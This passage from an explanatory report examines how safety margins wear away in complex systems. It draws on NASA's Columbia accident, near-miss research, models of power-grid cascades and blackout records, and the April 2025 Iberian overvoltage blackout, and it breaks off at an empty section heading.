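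The schedule also lost its slack. Before the International Space Station, NASA could delay one mission and fly another in its place, but station parts had to go up in a fixed order, so a week's delay could grow into months. NASA had promised to launch a section called Node 2 by 19 February 2004 to show the White House and Congress that it could keep to a plan. The date was realistic when managers chose it in 2001, but by late summer 2002 meeting it required ten launches in under 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the day, and the programmes recovered time by reducing tests and inspections and working through holidays. Senior managers told the board that there was no undue pressure, but most of the workforce disagreed, and the board concluded that the workforce was right.

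All this fits Rasmussen's model well, but it does not prove that the cuts made the Shuttle more dangerous. Foam had been falling off since the first flight, long before the cuts, and a 1994 review found that the early savings came mainly from consolidation that did little harm to the programme's capabilities. Challenger was also lost before the cuts began, when the pressure was to fly more often. NASA lost one Shuttle in its first 25 flights and one in the next 88, and in 2001 an official told Congress that upgrades had cut the risk by more than a factor of five. Two accidents are too few to tell whether the risk was rising or falling. The board's evidence is stronger on how NASA handled a known problem. NASA had fewer people to question the foam, and the schedule no longer left time to stop and investigate.

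In 1990, a committee led by the aerospace executive Norman Augustine warned that NASA was "allowing too little margin for the unexpected" and would probably lose another Shuttle within several years. NASA itself decided by early 2000 that its staff cuts had gone too far and began hiring again.

### Experiments on near misses

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested whether people mistake luck for safety. They define a near miss as an event in which chance helped to prevent a failure. In the first study, students, NASA employees and NASA contractors rated a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, but their ratings after a failure were significantly different.

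In the second set of studies, participants chose between a safer and a riskier course of action. In one study, both groups saw data on the chance of failure, but only one group also read about earlier near misses. People with the near-miss information tended to choose the riskier option. They felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. Surviving a danger is some evidence that it is smaller than it looked, but Dillon and Tinsley found that this did not fully explain the results.

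Much less is at stake in an experiment than in grounding the Shuttle fleet, but similar evidence exists elsewhere. Heinrich, Seifert and Then cite field data from 1978 suggesting that people who had escaped flood damage by luck let their insurance lapse. Expertise may not help much. Newswise's *disaster near misses can produce sense of security* reports that both risk analysts and members of the public chose less insurance after a near miss.

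The effect depends on how people interpret a near miss. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people took more risk when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened can make them more cautious. People could interpret Atlantis's return in 1988 either way.

### Organisations that stay safe

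Researchers who study high reliability organisations think drift is avoidable. In the 1980s, a group at Berkeley that included Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts observed US Navy aircraft carriers, where young and constantly changing crews launch and land jets in quick succession on a crowded deck. Serious accidents were rare, and the group gave much of the credit to the crews' habits. Several people watched each critical task, sailors could report their own mistakes without fear, and even junior crew members could stop a landing. Commercial aviation also collects reports of small errors and treats them as warnings.

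On this view, NASA's accidents show what happens when such habits are missing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared the Shuttle programme with organisations that put reliability ahead of efficiency and schedule, and found that it fell short. Some evidence also suggests that leaders can make a difference. Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University found that NASA recorded and used near misses better when its leaders stressed safety and the importance of the project, according to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*. NASA was reporting few near misses when Columbia flew.

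Charles Perrow and the political scientist Scott Sagan were not persuaded. Perrow's theory holds that accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems. An aircraft carrier has a good deal of slack, because it is generously staffed, practises constantly and can wave a jet off for another attempt. Sagan searched the records of US nuclear forces, which had every reason to be careful, and found a series of close calls during the Cold War, including some that safety systems had caused.

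NASA's history also suggests that good habits may not last. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board noted that the agency's safety engineering once had a reputation as the finest in the world. After Challenger, NASA moved control of the Shuttle programme to headquarters to improve the communication of warnings. In 1996 it moved control back to Houston, and the official who ran the programme resigned after arguing that this restored the flawed structure from before the accident.

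Rasmussen expected this kind of relapse, because a safety campaign works only while it continues to counter the pressure to save money and effort. Extra margin may not last either, since people tend to use it up. Rasmussen preferred to find the limit and make it visible, and thought that working close to a known limit could be safer than a wide margin that shrinks unnoticed. NASA had not looked for this limit. Before Columbia, it had never tested what would happen if foam from the ramp hit the front edge of a wing.

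## Power grids: why operating margins wear away between large blackouts

Grid operators, unlike NASA before Columbia, work to an explicit limit. Under the N-1 rule, a power grid must survive the sudden loss of any single component, such as a generator or a transmission line. Large blackouts still happen. One on 14 August 2003 cut off power to an estimated 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), it interrupted 61,800 megawatts of demand, left some places without power for four days, and cost the United States alone between $4 billion and $10 billion.

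### How one failed line overloads another

When a transmission line fails, the power it was carrying moves almost instantly to other lines, some of them far away. The extra current heats those lines, so they expand and sag. If a line sags too close to a tree, current jumps across the gap and automatic equipment disconnects the line. Its power then moves to the remaining lines.

Suppose three identical parallel lines connect two cities, and each can carry 100 units. If each carries 60 units and one line fails, the other two carry 90 each and stay within their limits. At 70 units per line, the same failure would push the other two to 105 each and overload them. The N-1 rule therefore allows no more than about 67 units per line, so a third of the capacity has to stay idle.

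After the first loss, the rule applies again to the two remaining lines. Each may now carry only 50 units, because either might have to take over the other's load. Operators in North America have 30 minutes to comply with the rule again. In the example, if 180 units were flowing, they would have to find another route or another source for 80 of them, or cut off customers.

The 2003 blackout began with failures at FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio. Its computers started to fail at 14:14. From 15:05 it lost three high-voltage lines, one after another, and by 15:39 the smaller lines that had taken up their load were failing too. The major Sammis–Star line disconnected at 16:05:57. Less than five minutes later, the north-eastern grid had broken into separate islands, most of which could not balance supply and demand.

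The Task Force concluded that the blackout could have been prevented. NERC, the industry body that wrote the N-1 rule for North America, adds in *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) that "blaming a tree for contacting a line serves no useful purpose", since somebody was responsible for trimming it. NERC could not force anyone to comply, so it relied on peer pressure and mutual self-interest. But most of the people who lost power lived far from FirstEnergy's territory and had no say in how the company trimmed trees or maintained computers.

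### A thousand components and a small push

*Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2007) uses simplified models to study why large blackouts keep happening, which an inquiry into a single blackout cannot explain. The simplest model, CASCADE, has 1,000 identical components in place of wires and power stations. Each component starts with a random load between a lower bound and 1, and fails when its load exceeds 1. A disturbance adds 0.0004 to every load, and each component that fails adds another 0.0004 to all the others.

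The damage depends on how many of the 1,000 components are within 0.0004 of their limit. If the average load is 0.6, the loads are spread between 0.2 and 1. An extra load of 0.0004 is one two-thousandth of that range, so it overloads half a component on average. If the average load is 0.9, the loads are spread between 0.8 and 1, and the same extra load overloads two components on average.

| Average load | Range of loads | Further failures per failure | Chance that nothing fails | Size of cascades |
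|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 to 1 | 0.5 | 61% | Large ones are extremely rare |
| 0.8 | 0.6 to 1 | 1 | 37% | Roughly a power law |
| 0.9 | 0.8 to 1 | 2 | 14% | 80% chance that all 1,000 fail |

Raising the average load from 0.8 to 0.9 adds only an eighth to it, but makes total collapse the usual result of a small disturbance rather than a rare one. At 0.9, either a handful of components fail or they all do. Until a disturbance comes, the heavily loaded system works perfectly and delivers more.

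### Why one is the critical value

The branching parameter, *λ*, is the average number of further failures that each failure causes. Epidemiologists use the same idea when they count how many people each patient infects. If *λ* is 0.5, one initial failure leads to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 failures in total. The general formula for the total is 1/(1 − *λ*), which gives 10 failures when *λ* is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99.

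At exactly 1, the formula breaks down. In an unlimited system, every cascade would still die out eventually, but some would grow so large that the average size would be infinite. Above 1, each round of failures tends to be bigger than the last, and a cascade that survives its first few rounds usually continues until it runs out of components.

Near the critical value, the chance of a cascade with exactly *r* failures is proportional to *r*^(−1.5), which is a power law. Below 1 the power law holds only up to a size of about

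*r*₀ = 1 / (*λ* − 1 − ln *λ*)

and larger cascades are much rarer than the power law implies. The cut-off is about 5 failures when *λ* is 0.5, about 190 when it is 0.9 and about 20,000 when it is 0.99. A grid of 1,000 components with a parameter of 0.99 would therefore look the same in the records as one exactly at the critical point.

The N-1 rule deals with the first failure, whereas the branching parameter describes how far failures spread after that. Dobson and colleagues propose estimating the parameter from outage records and setting an operating limit on how close it can get to 1, alongside the limits on temperature and voltage.

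### Demand grows until something fails

CASCADE shows what happens at a given load, but not why a grid would run near the critical load. To study that question, Dobson and colleagues used OPA, a simulation named after its developers' institutions (Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the power engineering research centre PSerc, and the University of Alaska). It models power stations, customers and lines, with power flows that obey simplified circuit laws.

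On each simulated day, a few lines may fail at random. The program reroutes power so that as few customers as possible are cut off, and any line that ends up overloaded may also fail. This continues until no more lines fail. Between days, demand rises at a rate of about 2% a year, and any lines involved in a blackout get a little more capacity. The program also adds generators when spare generating capacity runs low.

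When margins are wide, blackouts are rare, so few lines get upgrades and growing demand uses up the margin. As margins narrow, blackouts become frequent and lead to upgrades that restore some of the margin. In one simulation run, the average line settled at about 70% of its capacity, although the program set no such target. With suitable rules for adding generators, blackout sizes followed a power law. Dobson and colleagues took the idea from self-organized criticality, with rising demand corresponding to sand falling on a pile and blackouts to avalanches.

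Operating margins shrink slowly enough that the loss is easy to miss. If the load on a line grows 2% a year, it takes 17 years to rise from 50% of the line's capacity to 70%. In later versions of OPA, a line gains 7% more capacity after a blackout, which the same growth uses up in less than four years.

Unlike the program, real engineers also respond to near misses and to blackouts they find in simulations, though Dobson and colleagues say these responses are less intense than those to actual blackouts. They do not assume that running near the critical point is a mistake. Carrying less power costs a company money every day, and Dobson and colleagues thought it was too early to say whether the avoided blackouts would be worth that cost.

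### Fewer small outages, more large ones

If blackouts prompt upgrades, preventing small ones could be dangerous. Dobson and colleagues report a test of this on a standard network with 118 buses, the junctions where lines, generators and customers meet. Normally, an overloaded line in OPA has some chance of failing. In the test, overloaded lines could not fail when there were fewer than ten of them, as if operators had become very good at handling minor trouble.

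Small outages became rarer, as intended, but large outages became more common once the network had settled into its new balance. Without small failures to trigger upgrades, demand could use up more of the margin before anything went wrong. Dobson and colleagues compare this to fighting small forest fires. The experiment includes the long-run feedback that Kreider and colleagues left out of their fire simulation, but it does so by assuming that lines in OPA gain capacity only after a blackout. A planner who added capacity in step with demand could prevent small outages without making large ones more common.

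A later experiment with the same program shows that some ways of preventing blackouts avoid the problem. In *Effects of demand control on the complex dynamics*, Carreras, Tchawou Tchuisseu and colleagues (2020) simulated a 400-node network in five-minute steps and added sudden bursts of demand, such as many appliances switching on together. Without any control, the bursts caused more blackouts, which led to more upgrades and so lowered the average load on the lines. Carreras and colleagues describe blackouts as a way for the system to release stress.

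They then let smart appliances postpone bursts when total demand was high and catch up when it was low. When the bursts were modest, blackouts were no more frequent than in a network without bursts, and the largest ones did not become more likely, though medium-sized ones increased a little. With larger bursts the control worked less well, and the postponed demand caused blackouts at night. The control seems to have succeeded because it moved demand to hours when the network had spare capacity, instead of letting operators run the same lines closer to their limits.

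### Larger grids have rarer but larger blackouts

Joining grids is one of the main ways to make them efficient, since one region's surplus can cover another's shortage. Carreras, Newman and Dobson (2014), in *Does size matter?*, used the OPA model to compare a single network of 1,600 nodes with 16 separate networks of 100 nodes each. The single network had fewer blackouts, and the average blackout cut off about the same share of demand in both cases. But the chance of a very large blackout was much higher in the single network, where blackout sizes had a power-law tail. Very large losses were extremely rare in the separate networks because they would have required several independent failures at once.

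This fits the claim that efficiency improves ordinary performance but makes extreme events worse. Whether the larger grid is worse overall depends on the cost of a big blackout and the reliability of the lines. Carreras and colleagues assumed that a blackout twice as large also lasts twice as long, making it four times as costly. Under that assumption, with moderately reliable lines, a single network was the better choice up to about 1,000 nodes. With less reliable lines, that limit fell to about 500. With more reliable lines, the single network was still better at 1,600 nodes, the largest size they tried. They suggest that loosely linked regions might combine the advantages of large and small networks.

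### Records of real blackouts

Blackout records from several countries roughly follow a power law, according to studies that Dobson and colleagues collected. The exponents below describe how quickly blackouts become rarer as their size increases. The last column converts each exponent into a more readable comparison.

| Country or region | Measure of size | Exponent | How many times rarer are blackouts at least ten times as large? |
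|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Energy not supplied | −1.6 | 4 |
| New Zealand | Energy not supplied | −1.6 | 4 |
| Norway | Power lost | −1.7 | 5 |
| China | Energy not supplied | −1.8 | 6 |
| China | Power lost | −1.9 | 8 |
| North America | Power lost | −2.0 | 10 |
| North America | Various | −1.3 to −2.0 | 2 to 10 |

If damage is proportional to size, large blackouts in all these places do at least as much harm in the long run as small ones. In Sweden, blackouts ten times as large happen about a quarter as often, so they do about two and a half times as much damage in total. A planner who treated failures as independent would expect almost no damage from the largest blackouts and so would miss a big part of the risk.

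The exponents are less certain than they look in the table. The North American records that Dobson and colleagues plotted cover only 15 years, from 1984 to 1998, and no power law can hold beyond a blackout of the whole grid. Other heavy-tailed distributions also fit the number of lines lost in an incident reasonably well. The five models that Dobson and colleagues compare give exponents from −1.4 to −1.6, while most of those from real blackout records are steeper, and some of the models count failed components instead of lost power. The match is close enough to take the models seriously, but not to favour any one of them.

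### Are large blackouts just blackouts of large cities?

A different theory needs no critical point. In *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids*, Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart (2020) trace the power law in blackout sizes to city sizes, which also follow a power law. When enough lines fail, the grid splits into islands, and an island that uses more power than it generates has to cut off customers. Where city sizes have a heavy tail, one big city often outweighs the others in its island combined, so the size of the shortage depends mostly on that city.

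The theory predicts that blackouts become rarer with size more quickly than in the branching model. At the critical point of a branching process, cascades at least ten times as large are only about three times as rare. Nesti and colleagues simulated networks in which cities at least ten times as large were about 23 times as rare, and blackouts on large networks had nearly the same tail. When they made the cities more even in size, the heavy tail disappeared. In US records, they found similar exponents for city populations and for the number of customers who lost power. They fitted only the largest events, because fits to all the data can give misleadingly low exponents.

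Nesti and colleagues also simulated the German grid over a year of hourly conditions. When they set the lines' normal limits at 70% of their emergency limits, nearly 98% of blackouts involved a single island breaking away. When they raised the normal limits to 90% of the emergency limits, 90% of blackouts still did. A branching process would instead produce large blackouts through many small steps. The simulation did not produce a power law, which they attribute to the network's size. It had fewer than 600 nodes, and they estimate that around 10,000 would be needed.

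In *Heavy tails in dynamic flow networks*, Janicka, Sloothaak and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to road traffic and other networks in which overloads spread. They proved that, under fairly mild conditions, the losses inherit a heavy tail from the demands on the network. They also say that researchers have not agreed on whether the existing general models explain the power laws.

If city sizes cause the power law in blackout sizes, the power law is not evidence that margins have worn away, because a grid with ample margins would show it too. More capacity would make blackouts of every size rarer without changing the ratio of large to small. Nesti and colleagues expect the improvement to be modest and would rather spend money on local generators and batteries that help people get through a blackout. Janicka and colleagues are more hopeful that upgrades can bring worthwhile gains in large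 networks. Nesti and colleagues also cite evidence that very long blackouts are much rarer than very large ones. This casts doubt on the assumption that duration grows in step with size, and therefore on the estimates of an optimal grid size.

City sizes are a good explanation for the heavy tail in the number of customers cut off, but a less obvious one for the number of lines that fail, which also has a heavy tail in North American records.

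### A compromise between safety and cost

Grid companies might also choose to operate near the critical point. Kornbluth, Cwilich and colleagues (2020), in *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid*, suggest that companies want to avoid the catastrophic blackouts that become possible when each failure causes more than one other, but don't want to pay for more protection than this requires. A company that spends just enough will keep the branching parameter slightly below 1. This explanation differs from OPA, in which the margin wears away without anyone choosing its final size.

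Kornbluth and colleagues offer this as a conjecture and did not examine any company's decisions. They tested whether the N-1 rule itself produces a power law. They gave every line in several simulated grids just enough capacity to survive the loss of any one other line, then removed two lines at random. In about 97% of runs, nothing else overloaded. In most of the grids, the cascades in the other runs were almost all either very small or very large. In a model of the western US grid, a typical large cascade took out 6% of all lines if overloaded lines failed one at a time and about 40% if they failed together.

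A power law appeared in the western model only when Kornbluth and colleagues gave every line much more spare capacity, roughly double its normal load. They saw a similar pattern in a simpler model by Motter and Lai, which sends traffic along the shortest path and ignores circuit laws. Kornbluth and colleagues conclude that the N-1 rule is neither necessary nor sufficient for a power law. Their results also make the records harder to interpret, because a power law in these simulations indicated strong protection, while the all-or-nothing collapses occurred in weakly protected grids.

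They also cite a simulation by Ren and others in which repeated upgrades under growing demand led to a distribution without a heavy tail. A feedback loop between demand and upgrades therefore does not always lead to a critical point, and the details of the upgrade rule matter. Highly optimized tolerance is another candidate explanation. According to Dobson and colleagues, Stubna and Fowler fitted a version of it to the North American records, and the fit improved when the model allowed for planners putting some protection in the wrong place.

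### Are real grids near the critical point?

The most direct test of OPA uses the western North American grid. Carreras, Reynolds-Barredo and colleagues compared OPA's output with national blackout records and with 8,864 line outages that one utility logged over ten years (*Validating the OPA cascading blackout model on a 19402 bus transmission network*). On network models of the grid with 1,553 and 2,504 buses, OPA reproduced the sizes of blackouts, the number of lines lost and the way failures spread.

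The model matched the records badly on the most detailed map, which has 19,402 buses. More than half of that map's lines are on tree-like branches, where losing one line always cuts someone off. Carreras and colleagues got a good match again after making overloaded lines on those branches ten times less likely to fail. They give a plausible physical reason for the change, but they chose its size to fit the data. They also had to assume that one utility's outages were typical of the whole western grid. The exercise shows that the loop of growth and repair can reproduce the pattern in the records, but not that it caused that pattern.

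Even in OPA, the power law depends on how reliable the lines are. In *Critical behavior of power transmission network complex dynamics in the OPA model*, Carreras, Reynolds-Barredo and colleagues (2019) varied the chance that an overloaded line fails in a network of 1,600 nodes. A power law was credible only when that chance was between about 1.8% and 2.8%. Outside that range, a lognormal distribution, which has a thinner tail, usually fitted better. Carreras and colleagues placed the grids of developed countries in or just below the critical region, but they based this on the grids' general reliability and did not measure each one.

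In *Improving power-grid systems via topological changes*, Ódor, Papp and colleagues (2023) simulated how generators across Europe stay synchronised. Cascades followed a power law when the grid was close to losing synchrony. Near that point, adding lines at weak spots helped, but in some less favourable conditions it made cascades larger. The researchers had to treat the strength of the coupling between generators as an adjustable number, so the simulation also can't be used to determine how close the real grid is to losing synchrony.

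In *Predicting Power Grid Failures Using Self-Organized Criticality*, Salvaña and Tangonan (2025) try to measure from outage records how close a grid is to a large blackout. They tracked the power-law exponent of outage sizes in Texas over 180-day moving windows. It fell from 1.45 in 2018 to 0.95 in 2020 and 0.62 in 2021, the year of a winter power crisis that killed more than 200 people. They argue that an exponent below 1 would have given 6 to 12 months' warning.

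The evidence for this is weak. Salvaña and Tangonan looked at one crisis after the fact, and the exponent also dropped below 1 at several other times between 2014 and 2022. They justify the threshold by saying that the average outage becomes infinite below 1, but in their formula this already happens at 2, and every value they found was lower than that. The crisis was also a poor test of a theory about overloaded lines, because it began when extreme cold shut down power stations and their gas supplies. They would need to show that the signal works on other grids, with a threshold fixed in advance.

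*Cascading Failures and Critical Infrastructures in Future Renewable European Power Systems* (2026) reports that grids are carrying more power over long distances as regions trade electricity and wind and solar farms are concentrated in certain areas, which makes cascades of overloaded lines more likely. A high share of wind and solar power does not seem to make blackouts worse by itself, and much depends on how engineers connect it. Grids can also fail for reasons other than overloaded lines, as in April 2025, when Spain and Portugal lost power mainly because of voltage problems.

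## The Iberian blackout of April 2025

The blackout that hit mainland Spain and Portugal at 12:33 on 28 April 2025 spread because the voltage was too high, unlike the 2003 blackout, which spread through overloaded power lines. In 2025, lightly loaded lines helped to raise the voltage. According to Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025), Spain lost 25,638 megawatts of demand and Portugal 5,900, which was all the power the two countries were using. Operators had restored Portugal's grid by 00:22 and Spain's by 04:00. A panel of 49 experts set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published its final report in March 2026. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes the event as Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first of its kind.

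### Voltage and reactive power

Voltage is the electrical pressure that drives current through a line. Spain's largest lines operate at about 400 kilovolts (kV). Too much voltage can damage equipment, so protective relays disconnect a power plant when its voltage rises above a set level.

In an alternating-current grid, some energy moves back and forth between power plants and the electric and magnetic fields around lines and machines, without doing work for customers. Engineers call this reactive power and measure it in megavars (MVAr). Supplying reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. The effect is mostly local, so spare capacity to absorb reactive power in the north of a country does little to lower voltage in the south.

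A transmission line both supplies and absorbs reactive power. Its electric field supplies it at a rate that hardly depends on how much power the line carries, while its magnetic field absorbs it at a rate that grows with the square of the current. Suppose a line supplies 100 MVAr and absorbs 120 MVAr at full load, a net absorption of 20 MVAr. At half load it absorbs only 30 MVAr, so it supplies a net 70 MVAr. Sending less power along a line therefore tends to raise the voltage.

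Grid operators can lower the voltage with generators, which respond within a fraction of a second if their controls follow the voltage. They can also connect shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. In Spain, staff switched the reactors manually.

### Half an hour of oscillations

The trouble began at 12:03, when voltage and power started to oscillate about 0.6 times a second. The oscillation lasted almost five minutes and moved the voltage by up to 30 kV in the worst-affected places. Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, described it in *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) and traced it to a solar plant in the province of Badajoz, probably to a fault in the plant's own controls. At 12:19 a slower oscillation followed, the kind that occurs when the grids of Iberia and the rest of Europe swing against each other.

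Control-room staff followed an agreed procedure by connecting more lines, cutting exports to France and Portugal, and setting a direct-current link to France to carry constant power. These measures calmed the oscillations but raised the voltage, because the extra lines supplied reactive power and smaller exports left the existing lines more lightly loaded. Staff had also disconnected some of the shunt reactors, which lower voltage, when the voltage dipped during the oscillations.

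The choice of plants made the problem worse. To reduce exports, the balancing market accepted the cheapest offers to cut output, which came mainly from solar plants in the south. Power from there travels along many lines to France, so the cut reduced the load on all of them. The plants also absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, so they absorbed less after the cut.

From 12:22, voltages rose across the country, and staff began to reconnect shunt reactors. They also asked a gas plant in Andalusia to start up to help control the voltage, but it needed an hour and a half to start.

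### How the disconnections spread

The times below come from ENTSO-E's media briefing, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026). The reactive power figures come from *The Iberian Blackout* by Albustami and Taha (2026), two engineers at Vanderbilt University who drew on the full report.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large renewable plants cut output by about 500 MW and absorb roughly 100 MVAr less |
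| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects plants producing 355 MW and absorbing 165 MVAr |
| 12:33:16 | Plants producing 727 MW disconnect in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Plants producing 928 MW disconnect in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Iberia falls out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

When the Granada plants disconnected, they stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage at neighbouring plants. Each further disconnection did the same. In a simplified example with four plants, A to D, losing any one raises the voltage at the others by 3 kV. Each plant has a relay that disconnects it at a set voltage limit. B starts 2 kV below its limit, C 5 kV below and D 8 kV below. If A disconnects, the 3 kV rise disconnects B. Losing B brings the total rise to 6 kV, which disconnects C, and losing C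 brings it to 9 kV, which disconnects D. If B had started 4 kV below its limit, only A would have disconnected.

Rooftop solar panels also disconnected. More power then flowed to nearby customers and less along some transmission lines, which raised the voltage again. Meanwhile, the lost generation left Iberia short of power. Automatic equipment responded by cutting off customers, the standard remedy for a shortage, but cutting demand also reduces the flow on transmission lines, which raises the voltage. ENTSO-E's experts found that the equipment could not stop a blackout caused by overvoltage.

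### Outdated rules

Spain allowed the voltage on its 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV, whereas Portugal's limit was 420 kV. The trade publication Digital Substation traces the Spanish limit to an operating procedure from 1998 and notes that European rules specify a range of 380 to 420 kV. Meyer-Tien reports in *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage* that generators could disconnect at 435 or 440 kV. Spain's limit was therefore at most 5 kV below the voltage at which generators could disconnect, while a limit of 420 kV would have left a margin of 15 or 20 kV.

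This limit does not explain the first disconnection, because the transmission voltage near Granada was only 417.9 kV when the transformer disconnected. The transformer's relay measured the voltage on the lower-voltage side, which was higher relative to its normal level than the transmission voltage was, because of the transformer's fixed setting.

A second rule kept wind and solar plants from helping to control voltage. A 2014 royal decree required them to operate at a fixed power factor, a constant ratio between reactive and ordinary power. A plant on this setting absorbs the same amount of reactive power at 400 kV as at 430 kV, and it absorbs less when clouds or market prices reduce its output. Modern solar and wind plants can respond to voltage in well under a second, but the rules did not require them to.

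Just before the final rise in voltage, these unresponsive plants, which ran at fixed power factor, were absorbing about 2,300 MVAr of reactive power in southern Spain, while conventional units were absorbing only 74, according to figures that Albustami and Taha take from the final report. The grid thus relied on plants that high voltage would disconnect to absorb much of its reactive power.

A procedure from 2000 required large conventional generators in Spain to control voltage. Each generator calculated how much reactive power it should absorb or supply, and Red Eléctrica checked the results afterwards. A generator passed if at least 9 of the 12 samples in an hour (75%) were right. The procedure did not specify how fast generators had to respond, and ENTSO-E's experts found no economic consequence for failing.

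### Missed duties

On the morning of the blackout, several conventional generators fell below 75%. The experts did not declare this a breach, because some generators may have had exemptions, but Red Eléctrica says that several units failed to do the minimum the rules required. Simulations by panel members from outside the company support its view that this mattered, since they showed no blackout when the generators absorbed more reactive power.

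Many plants' relays were also badly set. Digital Substation reports that at least ten disconnections broke the applicable requirements. Some relays acted instantly, or measured voltage away from the plant's connection to the grid. A sensitive relay protects its owner's equipment, while most of the harm from an unnecessary disconnection falls on everyone else, which is an externality. A wrong setting can also be a simple mistake.

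### What cost saving contributed

The clearest link between the blackout and efficiency is the choice of which plants ran. Cheap offers were accepted in the balancing market without regard to their effect on voltage in the south. Solar plants also adjust their output within seconds of a price change, which Red Eléctrica describes as good for their owners but not necessarily for grid stability.

Keeping gas plants running to control voltage costs money. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the American research institute EPRI, found that for the day of the blackout, Red Eléctrica had scheduled the fewest voltage-controlling units of any day in 2025. One generator had dropped out the night before and nobody had replaced it. Iberdrola and Endesa, two utilities that own power plants, paid for the review. The review does not show that Red Eléctrica left units out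 to save money.

Relying on manual switching for the shunt reactors may also have been a way to save money, but the evidence for this is weaker. About 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32, and staff had no time to connect the rest. EPRI counted more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning. It says automatic switching works but Spain has made little use of it. Nobody has shown whether cost was the reason.

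The blackout is therefore only partial evidence that optimisation makes systems fragile. Market incentives narrowed the margin in the last half hour, but several of the underlying weaknesses came from outdated rules for power plants. Changing the controls on a solar plant need not make it much less efficient.

### Why the N-1 check missed it

According to the calculations, the grid met the N-1 rule that morning. Digital Substation's account of the final report says that in every coordination calculation the system could survive any single loss. Red Eléctrica (2026) also cites the report as saying that all the analyses met the required security criteria.

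A standard N-1 calculation removes one component and works out the flows and voltages after the grid has settled. It checks transmission lines, not the relays inside power plants. In the example with four plants, removing A would raise the voltage by 3 kV. The grid would pass the check because the voltage would still be within its limit, even though a rise of only 2 kV would trigger B's relay.

In June 2025, Red Eléctrica (2025) explained that its daily planning calculations always assumed, too, that all generators would meet their obligations. The company did not monitor compliance in real time, so the plan could look secure even if the grid had less voltage control than expected.

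Red Eléctrica argues that the rule covers one failure, whereas incorrect disconnections caused at least nine. That is a reasonable defence against the charge of breaking the rule, but the failures were not independent, so the event was not a run of bad luck. It was a correlated failure, in which many units fail together because they share a weakness or an exposure. The plants were all exposed to high voltage, and each one that disconnected raised the voltage further.

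The danger signs also stayed within other official thresholds. The blog post *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026) reproduces part of the final report that applies Europe's scale for grid incidents. The oscillations did not violate any of the scale's criteria. Voltage in Spain was more than 10% above normal for 16 seconds before the collapse, but high voltage counts as a violation on the scale only after 30 seconds.

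### Checking the relays

Albustami and Taha designed a check for this kind of cascade. It starts from the current state of the grid and a list of possible events, such as a plant disconnecting, a drop in solar output or an operator switching a line. For each event, a model calculates how far the voltage at every plant's relay would rise over the next second or so. It then divides the rise by the relay's remaining margin:

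*K*ᵢⱼ = (voltage rise at plant *i* caused by losing *j*) / (margin at plant *i*)

The method predicts that a relay will start to act when its values of *K* add up to 1 or more. In the earlier example, losing A gives B a value of 3/2, or 1.5, so B is affected next. C gets 0.6 from A and 0.6 from B, a total of 1.2. The calculation repeats until no more plants are affected. For relays with a time delay, the method also checks whether the voltage stays high long enough. It then looks for the cheapest fast change in reactive power that would keep every relay below its limit.

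The method was tested on 185 events in four standard model grids, using full simulations as the benchmark. In the simulations, 55 events caused further disconnections within a second. The method flagged all 55 and raised five false alarms. It predicted the first disconnections well but overestimated how far many cascades would spread. In one grid, having plants absorb an extra 73 MVAr prevented all four disconnections in the worst predicted cascade. Manually switched reactors could not act quickly enough to help.

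Albustami and Taha also adapted an artificial grid of 2,000 nodes to resemble Spain's before the blackout. When renewable plants reduced their output by 708 MW over 48 seconds, a cascade followed and the region separated 4.1 seconds after the first disconnection. Nothing disconnected without the reduction, and nothing large disconnected when the renewable plants adjusted their reactive power to the voltage. In a hypothetical case where disconnected plants kept absorbing reactive power, the initial cascade stopped after five plants, but the region still separated later.

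The method flagged the drop in output before it happened, but it also flagged 45 of the 73 other events on the list. An operator would therefore have learned that the grid was in a dangerous state, but not which event would bring it down. The test also favours the method, because Albustami and Taha built the conditions after the blackout. Even so, the model does not match the real event closely. Its voltages rose more slowly than they did in Spain, and its plants then disconnected faster.

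Lack of data would be a bigger obstacle in a real control room. With only transmission-side measurements, the method could not assess 98% of the plants in the four model grids. Investigators of the Iberian blackout had trouble obtaining such data even afterwards.

### Unforeseeable or neglected?

In *28 de abril, un año después* (2026), Red Eléctrica calls the blackout unforeseeable. Albustami and Taha compare the exact sequence of events to a black swan, a rare event that people can hardly predict, because it combined two sets of oscillations, the operators' response, drops in output and faulty relays. But they call the mechanism a "gray rhino", a likely and visible threat that people neglect. Narrow voltage margins, fixed power factors, manually operated reactors and poor compliance were all visible before April 2025.

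Hindsight makes such signs easier to pick out, but some had already caused trouble. EPRI found that Spain's grid had repeatedly exceeded its voltage limits and that overvoltage had often disconnected plants and customers. Shortly after 11:00 on the day of the blackout, the voltage rose by about 30 kV in some places within five minutes, and railway transformers at two substations near Zaragoza disconnected. In its own report, Red Eléctrica calls this a prelude to what could have happened elsewhere. The evidence suggests that the danger of overvoltage was neglected, though nobody could have predicted exactly when it would cause a blackout.

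### The argument over blame

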